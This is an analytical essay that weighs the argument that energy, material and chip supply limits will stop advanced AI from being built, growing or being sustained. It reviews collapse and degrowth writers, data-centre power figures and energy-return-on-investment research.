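# Energy and resource limits as an argument that advanced AI cannot be built or sustained

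## What the argument says and what AI physically requires

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on ordinary industrial inputs such as electricity, metals, purified silicon, natural gas and water. Some writers conclude that shortages of these inputs will stop AI, either before or after it changes society much. Most of them are either collapse writers, who expect industrial civilisation to decline or break down because of resource depletion and ecological damage, or supporters of degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should deliberately use less energy and material. Both groups draw heavily on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose computer models of population, industry and resources mostly ended in collapse before 2100.

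Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Frontier AI, the most capable models at a given date, needs growing amounts of energy, materials and specialised chips.
2. These inputs will soon become scarce or unreliable.
3. No substitute and no gain in efficiency will arrive in time to make up the difference.
4. So AI will stall before it becomes transformative, or fail afterwards.

"Transformative" means changing the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, though authors set the bar in different places.

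Premise 1 is well supported. The power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows that demand for compute, the amount of calculation AI uses, has grown faster.

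The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which mixes worries about unreliable supply with worries about depletion. Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* (2026) calls AI a heavy industry with a "hyper-fragile" supply chain, and gives the example of helium, which chip makers need and which a war in the Persian Gulf cut off at a major Qatari plant. That is a problem of unreliable supply, which engineers can fix by repairing the plant. Scarcity in the collapse writers' usual sense means that the good ore or the cheap oil has been used up, which engineers cannot reverse.

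On premise 3, the usual reply to worries about fossil fuels is that sunlight and wind do not run out. Do the Math, a blog about physical limits, counters in *Inexhaustible Flows?* (2024) that every renewable energy technology relies on materials that can run out. A similar objection applies to efficiency gains. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), Spencer and Singh (2026) find that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but they still expect total consumption to rise. Cheaper AI attracts more use, which economists call the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox. Newer uses, such as agents that work through long tasks on their own, also take far more energy each.

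The rebound effect is a good reason to believe premise 1 but a poor reason to believe premise 3, because it describes what people do when they can buy more electricity. If the supply stopped growing, better efficiency would yield more AI from the same power. Leading AI chips have recently gained 30–40% a year in performance per watt, according to Spencer and Singh's figures. Five more years at that pace would allow roughly four to five times as much computation from a fixed supply, provided that operators could still get new chips. The gains are slowing, so this estimate may be too high.

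### Cannot be built, cannot keep growing, cannot be sustained

Step 4 packs three claims together, and evidence against one of them can leave the others untouched.

Frontier AI already exists, so the claim that advanced AI cannot be built has to concern something more capable. Stiefel and Coggan, in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the energy use of present-day semiconductor computing will prevent a "superintelligence" from emerging. They reason that such a machine would outthink a human brain while being orders of magnitude less efficient, and that it would have to surpass a large population rather than one person, which multiplies the energy required. A single working system would refute this, as would a sound estimate showing that such a system could run on the power supply that countries have or are building. Because the argument assumes present-day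 computing, it weakens with every improvement in chips or algorithms. If no such system appears by some date, that would only weakly confirm the argument, since regulation, a lack of money or a missing idea could also hold AI back.

The claim that AI cannot keep growing is true if it means growing forever. The conference abstract *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* uses simple algebra to show that demand growing at any steady rate exhausts even vast energy resources surprisingly soon. It suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% a year to 15%, which would shorten the doubling time from about 23 years to five. The arithmetic is correct, but evidence can refute the claim only if it includes a specific limit. For example, a prediction that AI's power use will stop rising below some level is refuted if AI passes that level. Even a correct prediction of this kind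 may not be enough to support step 4, because AI could stop growing after it had become transformative, just as Britain stopped expanding its railways long after they had changed the country.

The remaining claim is that people might build advanced AI and then lose the ability to run it. Bart Hawkins Kreps, in Outside Chance's *A fragile frankenstein*, stresses that AI depends heavily on electricity at a steady, specific voltage, on global supply chains and on a large workforce that repairs things. If humanity drove itself to extinction, Kreps writes, the machines would stop working "as soon as the power lines break and the batteries run down." Kreps is arguing against the fear of a rogue AI, not forecasting industrial decline, but AI depends on these things in either case.

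A decline in energy and resources would also threaten hospitals and water pumps. The claim that AI "cannot be sustained" is specific to AI only if it means that AI would fail while much of the economy still worked, or that a society in decline would give it up early. Refuting that would take evidence that the parts of industry AI relies on (some power plants, a supply of replacement chips, and the people who maintain both) could survive a decline of the predicted size. No society with AI has gone through such a decline, and a data centre running well today is little evidence either way. The available evidence is therefore indirect, such as how large AI's needs are relative to total output, how long the equipment lasts, and how chip makers have coped with smaller shocks.

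### Rate limits and absolute limits

A rate limit restricts how fast something can grow, while an absolute limit caps how large it can ever become. Much of the disagreement between collapse writers and their critics comes from confusing the two.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy, is an example of a rate limit. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. This cap applies to each year's additions, so two years at the cap would add 50 GW. Manufacturers can also raise the cap by building new chip factories, which take about two years to bring into operation. Spencer and Singh report longer waits for power infrastructure, at two to three years for transformers, around five for gas turbines, and as much as five to ten for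 a grid connection in many places. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes that a data centre can be running within two to three years, so the computers are often ready before the power is. Spencer and Singh expect these constraints to slow construction in the near term and to "start to relax over time" after 2030.

Building more factories cannot raise an absolute limit, such as the amount of copper in the Earth or the amount of sunlight that reaches it. The magazine The New Atlantis calls the impossibility of endless growth on a finite planet "little more than a tautology." The claim is true by definition, but it gives almost no indication of when growth must stop. A limit a thousand times above current use would not affect what companies can build this decade.

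A limit on the rate of growth can act as an absolute limit in two ways. First, equipment wears out, so a cap on yearly additions eventually becomes a cap on the total. If manufacturers could never ship more than 25 GW of servers a year and each server lasted five years (a round number, for illustration), the working stock would level off at 125 GW, because every new server would then replace a worn-out one. Second, growth may face a deadline. If industrial decline were due in fifteen years, delaying AI by ten years would matter a great deal. This is probably the best argument that writers who predict collapse can base on today's bottlenecks, but it requires a date for the decline as well as a length for the delay, and the bottlenecks only help estimate the delay.

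### From the mine and the gas well to a working model

AI's physical supply chain starts with mining and gas extraction. In *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Van de Graaf (2025) lists copper, silicon, gallium, germanium and rare earths among the materials in chips and data centres, and says the copper in one very large campus can come close to a medium-sized mine's yearly output. Gas wells fuel many of the power plants and also yield helium as a by-product, which chip factories use to cool their machines and keep them free of contamination. Spencer and Singh report that nothing else currently matches helium for making high-performance chips.

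Chip factories turn purified silicon into AI accelerators, chips built to do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Nvidia designs most of them and, as Van de Graaf writes, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Other companies supply the memory, and a final stage called packaging encloses each chip and connects it to power and cooling.

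The finished accelerators go into data centres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that is just over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers then release it outdoors. The electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. The rest goes to other server components, networking, cooling and power losses.

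Training, one of the two kinds of work companies do in data centres, creates a model by having it learn patterns from vast amounts of data. Ostrovsky writes that a recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ calculations and occupies hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Companies use many times more compute on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs.

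Inference is running the finished model to do tasks. One chatbot response takes on the order of 10¹⁴ calculations, so a frontier training run involves about as much calculation as a trillion responses. ChatGPT had roughly a billion users by June 2026. With that many users, inference would match the final training run after about a thousand responses each, or much sooner with agents.

The difference between training and inference has practical consequences for the three conclusions. A trained model is a file on a server, and the energy used to train it has already been used. A shortage that ended all training would therefore leave AI at its current ability, and people could keep using existing models as long as they had electricity and could replace chips that failed. If a shortage ended inference, AI would immediately become unusable.

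### Power, energy and one conversion

News reports often confuse power with energy, and the mistake can make a shortage look much larger or smaller than it is. Power is the rate at which something uses energy. The usual unit for a large data centre is the gigawatt, a billion watts. Energy is the total over time, and for whole countries or industries the usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a trillion watt-hours. To get from one to the other, multiply by the hours. A year has 8,760 of them, so a 1 GW site running all year uses

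1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh.

Sites of this size now exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1.037 GW for the computing hardware alone. At full load all year, that hardware would use 9.1 TWh. Adding a fifth for cooling and other overhead, Epoch AI's default for companies like Amazon, brings the site to about 10.9 TWh, compared with 485 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2025. Real consumption will be lower, because capacity is the most a site can draw and the overhead figure is for peak conditions. The capacity is also an estimate, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

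A grid can also be short of power without being short of energy. Demand peaks for only a small number of hours, and many plants sit partly idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites a calculation that the US grid could serve another 76 GW of demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. This is hard in practice, or operators would already do it. But this kind of shortage is very different from the depletion that collapse writers describe.

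### Predicting that AI will stop and demanding that it should

Many critics of AI's resource use hold two positions at once. In Resilience's *AI Utopia, AI Apocalypse, and AI Reality* (2025), for example, Richard Heinberg, a writer on energy who died in July 2026, predicts that limits on energy, water and materials will restrain AI. He also recalls having called for an immediate ban on it because, he argued, it adds to the power of a species that already has too much power over the rest of nature. The two positions are compatible if AI can do serious damage before the limits restrain it. But they rest on different evidence, and they are in tension because the ban is urgent to the extent that AI works and spreads, while the prediction is that it will not get very far.

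Evidence of harm supports the demand that AI be limited. When xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods, according to an analysis that Ostrovsky cites. That is a reason to object to the turbines, but it has no bearing on whether they will run short of gas. Degrowth is also a proposal about what rich countries should do, and someone can support it while believing that AI could physically expand for decades.

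Demands can become constraints if enough people act on them. Spencer and Singh report that 20 data-centre projects in the United States, with an estimated investment of $98 billion, were blocked or delayed amid local concerns in the second quarter of 2025. Losing a permit stops a developer just as being unable to get a transformer does. But a council can reverse its vote, and another county may vote differently, so a blocked project is evidence about politics and only rarely about how much copper or gas is left.

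## Collapse and degrowth writers who say limits will stop AI

Richard Heinberg was a senior fellow for nearly twenty years at the Post Carbon Institute, which runs the website Resilience. He wrote four essays about AI between June 2023 and December 2025. He first feared that AI would hasten collapse, and only later predicted that limits would restrain it.

### Heinberg's prediction and his demand

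In *If You’re Driving Off a Cliff, Do You Need a Faster Car?* (Resilience, 2023), Heinberg called AI an accelerator, like money, metal weapons and fossil fuels before it. If AI made energy cheaper to produce, for example, people would use more of it. An industrial society already heading for collapse would have less time to change course.

His call for a ban came nine months later, in Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2024). Heinberg bases his case on AI's dangers, including engineered viruses, autonomous weapons, financial crises and finally human extinction. He mentions AI's use of energy, land and water only as a harm, and does not argue from scarcity. He wanted a global treaty but admitted that there were few precedents. His only recent example was the agreement to stop making most CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

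Heinberg turns to limits on AI itself in his June 2025 essay on AI utopia and apocalypse, published by Resilience. He writes that limits may keep AI from delivering paradise and may also keep it from becoming "an all-powerful grim reaper." Only one sentence of this argument concerns energy, water and materials, and far more of it concerns data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, and more and more of that text comes from AI rather than from people who check it against the world. Heinberg expects new models to learn the errors of older ones, a process known as model collapse.

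Heinberg predicts that companies and governments will keep investing in AI, society will come to depend on it, and it will change employment, education and the distribution of wealth. He expects its output then to degenerate into nonsense, after which people will either learn to live without it or confine it to narrow tasks. This is a version of the claim that AI cannot be sustained. It doesn't rule out building advanced AI, since the changes he expects before the decline would count as transformative under some definitions.

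Model collapse is weak support for that forecast. A trained model does not get worse when the text on the internet does. If a new model turned out worse than the last one, the developer could keep selling the old one or train on text collected before AI output became common. The likely worst case is that progress stops and models slowly go out of date. The decline has not begun either, since the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of June 2025.

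US electricity prices were rising more than twice as fast as the overall cost of living, and Heinberg (2025), in *Electricity Price Squeeze*, blamed mainly data centres. He expected natural gas, the country's largest source of electricity, to become more expensive because exporters were shipping more of it to Europe and because US shale gas production was forecast to peak between 2027 and 2030. The forecast came from a resource analytics firm that he links to but does not name. Shale wells run down quickly, so producers must keep drilling just to hold output steady.

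A peak in shale gas production would constrain growth, but existing power plants would still have fuel, because output at its peak is the highest it has ever been. The amount of trouble that followed would depend on how fast output then fell, and Heinberg gives no figure for that. He also says that the energy used for data processing barely responds to short-term changes in price, so households and other businesses have to cut back instead. If he is right, expensive electricity would hurt most of the economy before it hurt AI. The limit he does identify for AI is financial. Investors might stop paying for data centres, which could bring electricity prices down again.

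Heinberg still stood by the ban in June 2025, and Resilience's *In Memoriam* (2026) recalls his call for the abolition of AI. His prediction weakens the case for a ban based on fear of extinction, but it also gives a different reason for one. If society comes to depend on AI and then loses it, the loss will do damage that a ban before that dependence would avoid. Heinberg does not make this argument himself, but it is the best way to reconcile his prediction with his support for a ban. By December 2025 he was proposing the more modest step of having states and counties refuse permits for new data centres or require them to run on their own renewable power.

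### Hagens, Friedemann and Bull

Nate Hagens hosts The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy, the economy and the environment. In 2024 he introduced a conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who argues that companies racing to build AI more capable than people may destroy humanity and much else. Hagens said he thought "we're going to run into energy and other limits" before that happened, but added that he deferred to Schmachtenberger.

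This claim is about whether the limits or the dangerous AI would come first. It would be true if the limits arrived in fifty years and the AI would have taken sixty, but false if the limits arrived in ten years and the AI in five. Hagens doesn't give a date for either. If he is right, AI of the kind Schmachtenberger fears will not be built, though weaker systems might run for decades. Schmachtenberger also mentions that oil companies already use AI to interpret seismic records and find deposits more cheaply. This could change the order, because cheaper extraction would postpone a shortage, though it would also use up the deposits sooner.

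Alice Friedemann, who writes the website Energy Skeptic, is more dismissive. In a comment under Heinberg's ban essay on Resilience, she says that AI does not worry her, except that its demand for power is growing so much faster than the grid that it "may take the electric grid down." She also thinks that AI will never come close to the human brain, but that argument does not depend on resources. Grid operators can protect themselves from excess demand by making new customers wait, and connection queues of five to ten years suggest that many do. Waiting slows AI down, but it does less harm than a grid failure, which would also stop hospitals.

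Another commenter, Jan Steinman, replied that when "fossil sunlight" (coal, oil and gas) goes away, "AI will necessarily go away, too." This is an unqualified claim that AI cannot be sustained. But by Heinberg's figures, about 40% of US electricity already comes from other sources. Steinman's claim holds only if nobody could build and maintain dams, reactors, wind turbines and solar panels, or make chips, without fossil fuels. That may turn out to be true, but it needs a separate argument.

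Steve Bull, a Canadian collapse writer, accepts nearly every premise about limits but does not predict that they will stop AI. In *Today's Contemplation*, he describes a supply chain that depends on a single maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, data-centre hardware that operators replace every two to four years, and copper mines with declining ore. He thinks AI's expansion "would collapse overnight" if companies had to pay its full environmental and social costs. Because they do not have to, he concludes that AI will continue, but that it will fail to save industrial society and will worsen its problems. He also calls AI a "net energy sink," borrowing the idea of energy return on investment, which is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy used to get it. But every service, including hospitals and schools, uses more energy than it produces, and whether a society can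 sustain one depends on how much energy it has to spare and how it wants to use it.

### Degrowth writers mostly want AI to shrink

Supporters of degrowth often use the same facts about electricity, water and metals to argue that people should choose to limit AI. In *Resource Consumption of AI*, a talk at the 38th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, Thomas Fricke says degrowth is apparently the only escape from an "ecological nightmare." Fricke then asks how far people could shrink data centres without losing too much of their digital life, a question that would matter little if shortages were about to shrink them anyway.

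In *Maybe We Should Be the Ones Grokking*, Helene Langlamet, an editor at a group that campaigns for an economy of stable size, objects that xAI opened its Memphis data centre without first briefing the city council or the people living nearby. Her concern is who decides on such projects, and she does not predict that xAI will run out of any resource. She proposes that committees of local residents, chosen much as juries are, should make the decisions and that these should be binding.

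A reader of that essay, Philip Lawn, suggests turning a political choice into an absolute limit. A public authority would cap the total energy and materials the economy may use, auction the rights to use them, and let buyers trade those rights. Running a data centre would then cost more, people would use less AI, and Lawn expects many data centres would close. The cap would also deal with the rebound effect, since efficiency gains could not raise total use above it. But if AI were valuable enough, its owners could outbid steelmakers or households at the auction, and AI might keep growing inside a shrinking economy. Another reader, Robin Schaufler, raises a related objection that pornography, advertising and spam would win if information providers had to bid against one another.

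The evidence these writers collect can count against a prediction of shortage. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) uses the growth of data centres to attack the idea of endless economic growth. Its examples include three new gas plants in Louisiana for a single Meta data centre and gas generators in Utah with a combined capacity of 4 GW, more than the city of Austin uses. Anyone worried about the climate has reason to object to both projects, but in both cases AI developers found the power they wanted.

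### Servaas Storm's economic version

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, reaches a similar forecast without assuming that any resource is running out. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, predicts that the American data-centre boom will end in a crash. "Scaling" means improving models by adding more data, chips and money. Storm sees four bottlenecks:

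- Revenue: companies plan to spend more than $5 trillion on data centres between 2026 and 2030, and customers will not pay enough to cover it. Storm cites a JP Morgan estimate that the revenue needed, $650 billion a year, would be like charging every iPhone user an extra $35 a month.
- Debt: the companies will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that may be economically obsolete within two or three years.
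- Construction: the time needed to build a very large data centre will rise from about two years to seven or more, as suppliers run short of workers, materials, permits and grid connections.
- Diminishing returns: more data and chips no longer improve language models much, so scaling will not produce artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Gas turbines show how the construction bottleneck works. A turbine factory has to earn back its cost over two or three decades, and the three companies that dominate the market doubt that the AI boom will last that long, so they are expanding slowly. Storm reports that Mitsubishi was quoting delivery dates in 2030, and that the cost of building an efficient gas plant had risen from $722 per kilowatt of capacity in 2022 to between $2,200 and $2,500. The turbine makers could buy more steel and hire more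 people, but they fear being left with idle factories. That fear would fade if AI companies signed long contracts or paid for the factories themselves.

Storm's estimate of the labour shortage is probably too high. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 construction workers, and he extrapolates from this that 100 GW of data centres would need around 420,000. That would be right if builders worked on all 100 GW at the same time. If they spread the work evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, and each site took two years, about 40 GW would be under construction at once. At the same ratio, that would take about 167,000 workers, which is still a large number to recruit.

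The revenue and construction bottlenecks are also in tension. Storm expects a glut of data centres, with price wars that ruin the owners, but he also expects that companies will be unable to build data centres fast enough. A shortage of data centres would make existing computing capacity more valuable, which would help its owners repay their debts. A glut and a shortage could happen at different times or in different places, but they cannot both be what stops AI at a given moment.

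The claim about diminishing returns has held up least well. Storm wrote that generic AI products "are never going to actually work right." A year later, models were solving open problems in mathematics and completing long programming tasks largely on their own. The financial claims do not depend on the claim about diminishing returns, because a useful product can still lose money for the people who funded it.

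Storm concludes that AI cannot keep growing as its builders plan and that their strategy will not lead to general intelligence. He does not think AI will disappear, and he expects specialised tools, such as those for protein science and pharmaceutical research, to repay the investment in them because they need far less computing. A crash would also leave the data centres standing. A chip that is "economically obsolete" still works, and someone who bought it cheaply in a bankruptcy sale could run it as long as the income covered the electricity and upkeep.

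### The case for an "energy descent" and the replies to it

The most developed resource argument predicts an "energy descent", a long fall in the energy available to society. Its supporters expect oil production to decline before 2040 because producers extracted the cheapest deposits first. Replacing oil is slow because a new mine can take seven to fifteen years to open, and mining companies and turbine makers depend on diesel trucks and fossil-fuelled furnaces. They predict that scarcer energy will shrink the economy, leaving less money to replace oil, and that AI development will stall along with much else.

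The usual economic objection is that scarcity raises prices, and high prices give investors a strong reason to expand any substitute that already works. Supporters of the limits argument answer that prices can rise only so far before customers cannot pay and a recession begins, which cuts investment in substitutes just when it is most needed. The dispute depends mainly on whether substitutes are already cheap enough to grow without very high energy prices, because the ceiling on prices would then not matter much.

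A newcomer to LessWrong, a forum known for discussing AI risk, asked how likely it is that a decline in energy will seriously delay or end future AI development. The questioner pointed out that data centres need power and that mining and shipping their materials takes oil. The main respondent answered that oil is mostly a transport fuel and power stations rarely burn it, so coal and gas would be a better comparison. The respondent added that the total flows of renewable energy on Earth include about 170,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight and 424 TW of wind, while humans use less than 20 TW.

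Those totals rule out a shortage of sunlight, but people could capture only a small part of it, and the totals don't show how fast solar panels can be built. The respondent's construction figures are better evidence. The world added 632 GW of generating capacity in a recent year, and only 47 GW of it was non-renewable. Daytime solar power had become the cheapest electricity in most places, which bears directly on the crux about prices. The respondent also conceded that without plenty of hydropower or geothermal energy, a fully renewable grid would for now be "unrealistically hard and expensive."

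They then discussed *The Limits to Growth*. The questioner believed that Gaya Herrington, who compared the 1972 scenarios with later data, had confirmed the book's prediction of collapse. The respondent objected that two scenarios fitted the data about equally well, and that only one of them leads to collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress. If so, the data up to 2020 could not show which path the world was on. The respondent also objected that none of the scenarios allows renewable sources to replace fossil fuels, which was reasonable in 1972 but no longer is. Asked whether people would manage the change well enough, the respondent said "I don't know" and gave no probability.

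### What limits would mean for AI risk

Some people who expect an energy descent take comfort in the idea that a poorer world might be safer, since humanity can destroy itself with AI only while it has the energy to build and run dangerous systems. How much safer it would be depends on which claim about limits is true.

If physical limits prevent anyone from building AI that can outwit humanity, the risk of such an AI taking over disappears. The risks from existing models remain, including their use in cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons. If AI can be built but cannot keep growing, the risk of a takeover depends on the level at which growth stops. A slowdown would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, but developers would also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

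If AI can be built but not sustained, the dangers before the decline are no smaller, and the decline could add to them. Governments short of food and fuel would have less capacity to supervise AI companies, and a state that expected to grow weaker might rush to use AI while it could. Hospitals, banks and power companies could also come to rely on AI and then lose it, as Heinberg forecasts.

The order of events matters as much as whether the limits are real. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% if no limits intervene. They are 80% sure that industrial decline is coming, but think there is only a 25% chance that a decline would come before dangerous AI. The chance that limits take effect in time is then 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If the two risks are otherwise independent, the risk of catastrophe falls from 10% to 8%. Even someone who firmly expects decline should therefore worry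 about AI almost as much as before, unless they have good reason to think the decline will come first.

### Why a forecast is not evidence

A forecast can be informative on its own if its author has often been right about similar questions, and Hagens cites Schmachtenberger's record on AI as his reason for deferring to him. Otherwise, its value comes from the facts and reasoning behind it, which readers can check.

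Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read each other and share sources. Heinberg's 2023 essay draws on an interview that Hagens conducted with Schmachtenberger. Heinberg and Storm, who come from different fields, both cite the columnist Steven Vaughan-Nichols on model collapse and the same Apple paper on the weaknesses of AI reasoning. If that paper is wrong or out of date, both forecasts are weaker. Heinberg also acknowledges, "I've trained myself over the years to look for limits." Someone who looks for limits will find real ones that others miss, but may also underrate the ways around them.

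Another problem with vague forecasts is that no outcome can refute them. For example, the Truthdig essay on AI's supply chain, which ZNetwork also published, ends by arguing that every likely future for AI involves some kind of collapse. Either the industry fails, or AI becomes an existential threat, or it succeeds and leaves 99% of people as a permanent underclass.

Two of the other forecasts are specific enough to test. Storm was wrong about construction times if, in 2028, developers are still opening very large data centres about two years after starting construction. The firm that Heinberg relied on was wrong about US shale gas production if it is still rising in 2031.

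## Arguments from theory: energy return, complexity and exponential growth

Writers who predict collapse draw on theories about energy, complexity and growth that are older than modern AI. Each theory is partly true, but a theory about whole societies may imply little about one industry.

### Energy return on investment

It takes energy to get energy. Drilling rigs burn diesel, refineries burn gas, and solar-panel factories run on electricity. If a source delivers E units and producers use I units to obtain them, its energy return on investment (EROI) is E/I, and the share left for the rest of society is

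(E − I)/E = 1 − I/E = 1 − 1/EROI.

| EROI | Share left for society | Units producers must deliver for society to keep 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

When an energy source's energy return on investment (EROI) falls from 20 to 10, the share of its energy left for society drops from 95% to 90%. When its EROI falls from 5 to 2, that share drops from 80% to 50%. Energy researchers call this steep decline at low EROIs the net energy cliff, and *What Do EROIs Measure* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) puts its edge at an EROI of about 10 to 15. At an EROI of 1, a source yields only as much energy as producers used to obtain it.

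Many people who worry about net energy believe that fossil fuels are approaching this cliff and that renewables are already over it. Recent estimates give little support to the claim about renewables. In *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022) reviewed the published figures, put them on a common basis, and found that solar panels, wind and hydropower return ten or more times the energy invested, while oil returns notably less than ten. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022) gives their average for oil as about 4.2.

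*Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) gives an estimated EROI of 10.7 in 2020 for natural gas, which now powers many new data centres. The average for all fossil fuels was 8.5, down from 9.6 in 1971. By the formula above, the share of energy left for society fell from about 90% to 88%. These figures leave out the energy used to build wells and refineries, so the true returns are somewhat lower.

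Aramendia and colleagues also calculated the return in terms of the heat, light and motion that people get from the energy. Engines waste much of their fuel, so the average return on fossil fuels drops to 3.5 by this measure. Electrical equipment wastes less, so solar or wind power needs an EROI of only 4.6 to provide as much useful energy as the fossil fuels it replaces. Most published estimates for solar and wind are above 4.6, even after allowing for storage.

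Other researchers are more pessimistic. *A key feedback loop*, a paper on electricity and metals, describes a study by King and colleagues in which the shift to renewables reduced net energy enough to threaten current lifestyles. In another model, by Capellán-Pérez and colleagues, scarce energy and climate damage together caused a persistent recession.

### Why estimates of EROI disagree

Part of the disagreement is about where to measure EROI. Hall (2025), in *Energy return on investment (EROI)*, holds that it should be measured at "the point of capture from nature", which for gas is the well. Murphy and colleagues prefer the point of use, because processing and delivery often take more energy than extraction. In their hypothetical example, three fuels have EROIs of 100, 50 and 25 at the well or mine. If processing and delivering 100 units of each takes another nine units of energy, the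 EROIs fall to 10, 9.1 and 7.7, and most of the difference between them disappears. They also cite shale gas from Pennsylvania, which had an EROI of 40 at the well but only 10 as electricity on the grid. The lower figure is the relevant one for data centres, because they run on electricity.

Researchers also disagree about how to count fuel that producers burn themselves, such as gas that drives the pumps at a gas field. The standard formula counts it as an investment. Norway and Cavalié treat it as a production loss, since it never reaches society, and count only the energy that went into equipment and other outside supplies. The standard formula gives US oil and gas an EROI of about 11 in 2007, and theirs gives 15 to 24. For Chinese coal, the standard formula gives 25–35 and theirs gives 85–220. These gaps make little difference on the flat part of the curve, where even the coal's net share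 moves only from about 96–97% to 99%. Norway and Cavalié reply that the cliff depends on a broader EROI, which also counts inputs such as labour and infrastructure and is much lower, so the choice of formula could matter a great deal there.

Estimates of energy return also depend on the period they cover. A solar panel takes nearly all of its energy investment before it produces anything, so a calculation that covers only its first year will greatly understate its return, and one that covers only its second will greatly overstate it. Murphy and colleagues therefore count energy over the whole life of the equipment. That is the right way to compare technologies, but a country building solar farms very quickly still has to supply the energy up front.

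Nakaya and Matsushima (2025), in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy*, offer one of the few dated forecasts. They adapt ecologists' predator-prey equations, treating oil as the prey and the equipment that extracts and uses it as the predator. They fit the model to data from 1965 to 2012 and project that oil production will peak around 2041 and that oil's EROI will fall below 1 by 2081.

Nakaya and Matsushima's model assumes the decline. It makes EROI proportional to the oil still in the ground, which can only shrink, so the data affect only how fast EROI falls. Their version of EROI also counts the energy used for transport, vehicles and roads, so a value below 1 would not mean that wells take more energy to run than they yield. The model includes no electric vehicles or other substitutes for oil. A fall in oil production after 2041 would affect AI mainly through mining and shipping,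 because power stations burn little oil.

*Systemwide energy return on investment in a sustainable transition* (Sahin, Solomon and colleagues, 2024) models the electricity supply, which matters more to AI. The power system's EROI stays above 16 in all nine of the paper's global scenarios up to 2050. In the fastest-changing scenarios, EROI rises at first as solar and wind replace fossil fuels, then declines once these supply more than half of the electricity, because the system needs more and more batteries and stored gas. A rapid transition also takes a lot of energy early on, so the return is much lower when the paper counts each year's construction in the year it happens, though it never falls below 5.

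### How a lower EROI would affect AI

Suppose the EROI of the whole energy system fell from 10 to 5, a far bigger drop than in the past fifty years. Society would have about 11% less energy to use, unless producers raised total output by an eighth. Losing that much would hurt almost everyone. But data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the IEA, and electricity is only part of all energy use. Data centres could keep their supply, or even increase it, if other users gave up slightly more.

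At an EROI of 2, producers would have to use half of all energy just to get energy. The chip industry probably could not survive that, but none of the estimates above puts the power system close to that level. A falling EROI is therefore a reason to expect a poorer society. To conclude that AI would end, collapse writers also have to show that a poorer society would give it up.

### Tainter and the cost of complexity

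In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter set out a theory of why civilisations fall, which Butterick explains in an essay of the same name. In this theory, societies become more complex over time, and complexity takes money, labour and energy. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. These diminishing returns lead to collapse indirectly, because the society eventually uses so much to maintain itself that it cannot absorb a war or an epidemic that it would once have survived.

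Chip-making fits the first half of this theory well. For decades manufacturers improved chips mainly by shrinking the transistors, and each generation required more expensive factories and machines. The *Scientific American* opinion article *The Delusion of Infinite Economic Growth* predicted that the exponential rise in computing power would end by about 2025 because transistors could not get much smaller.

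It did not end, partly because engineers found other ways to add computing power, such as packing more of it into each server. This also makes servers harder to cool. Spencer and Singh report that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

Returns on spending have diminished in AI models too. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of its programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend, a trillion-dollar model would reach only 91%. The estimate was a fair guide to the effect of spending alone, but developers also found better training methods, so today's far better programming models cost a small fraction of a trillion dollars.

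When returns diminish, each further investment still brings some gain, but less than the one before. If the next generation of chips costs more than it is worth, manufacturers can keep making the current one. AI would then grow more slowly or level off at the ability it had reached. This supports the claim that AI cannot keep growing, but not the claim that existing AI cannot be sustained.

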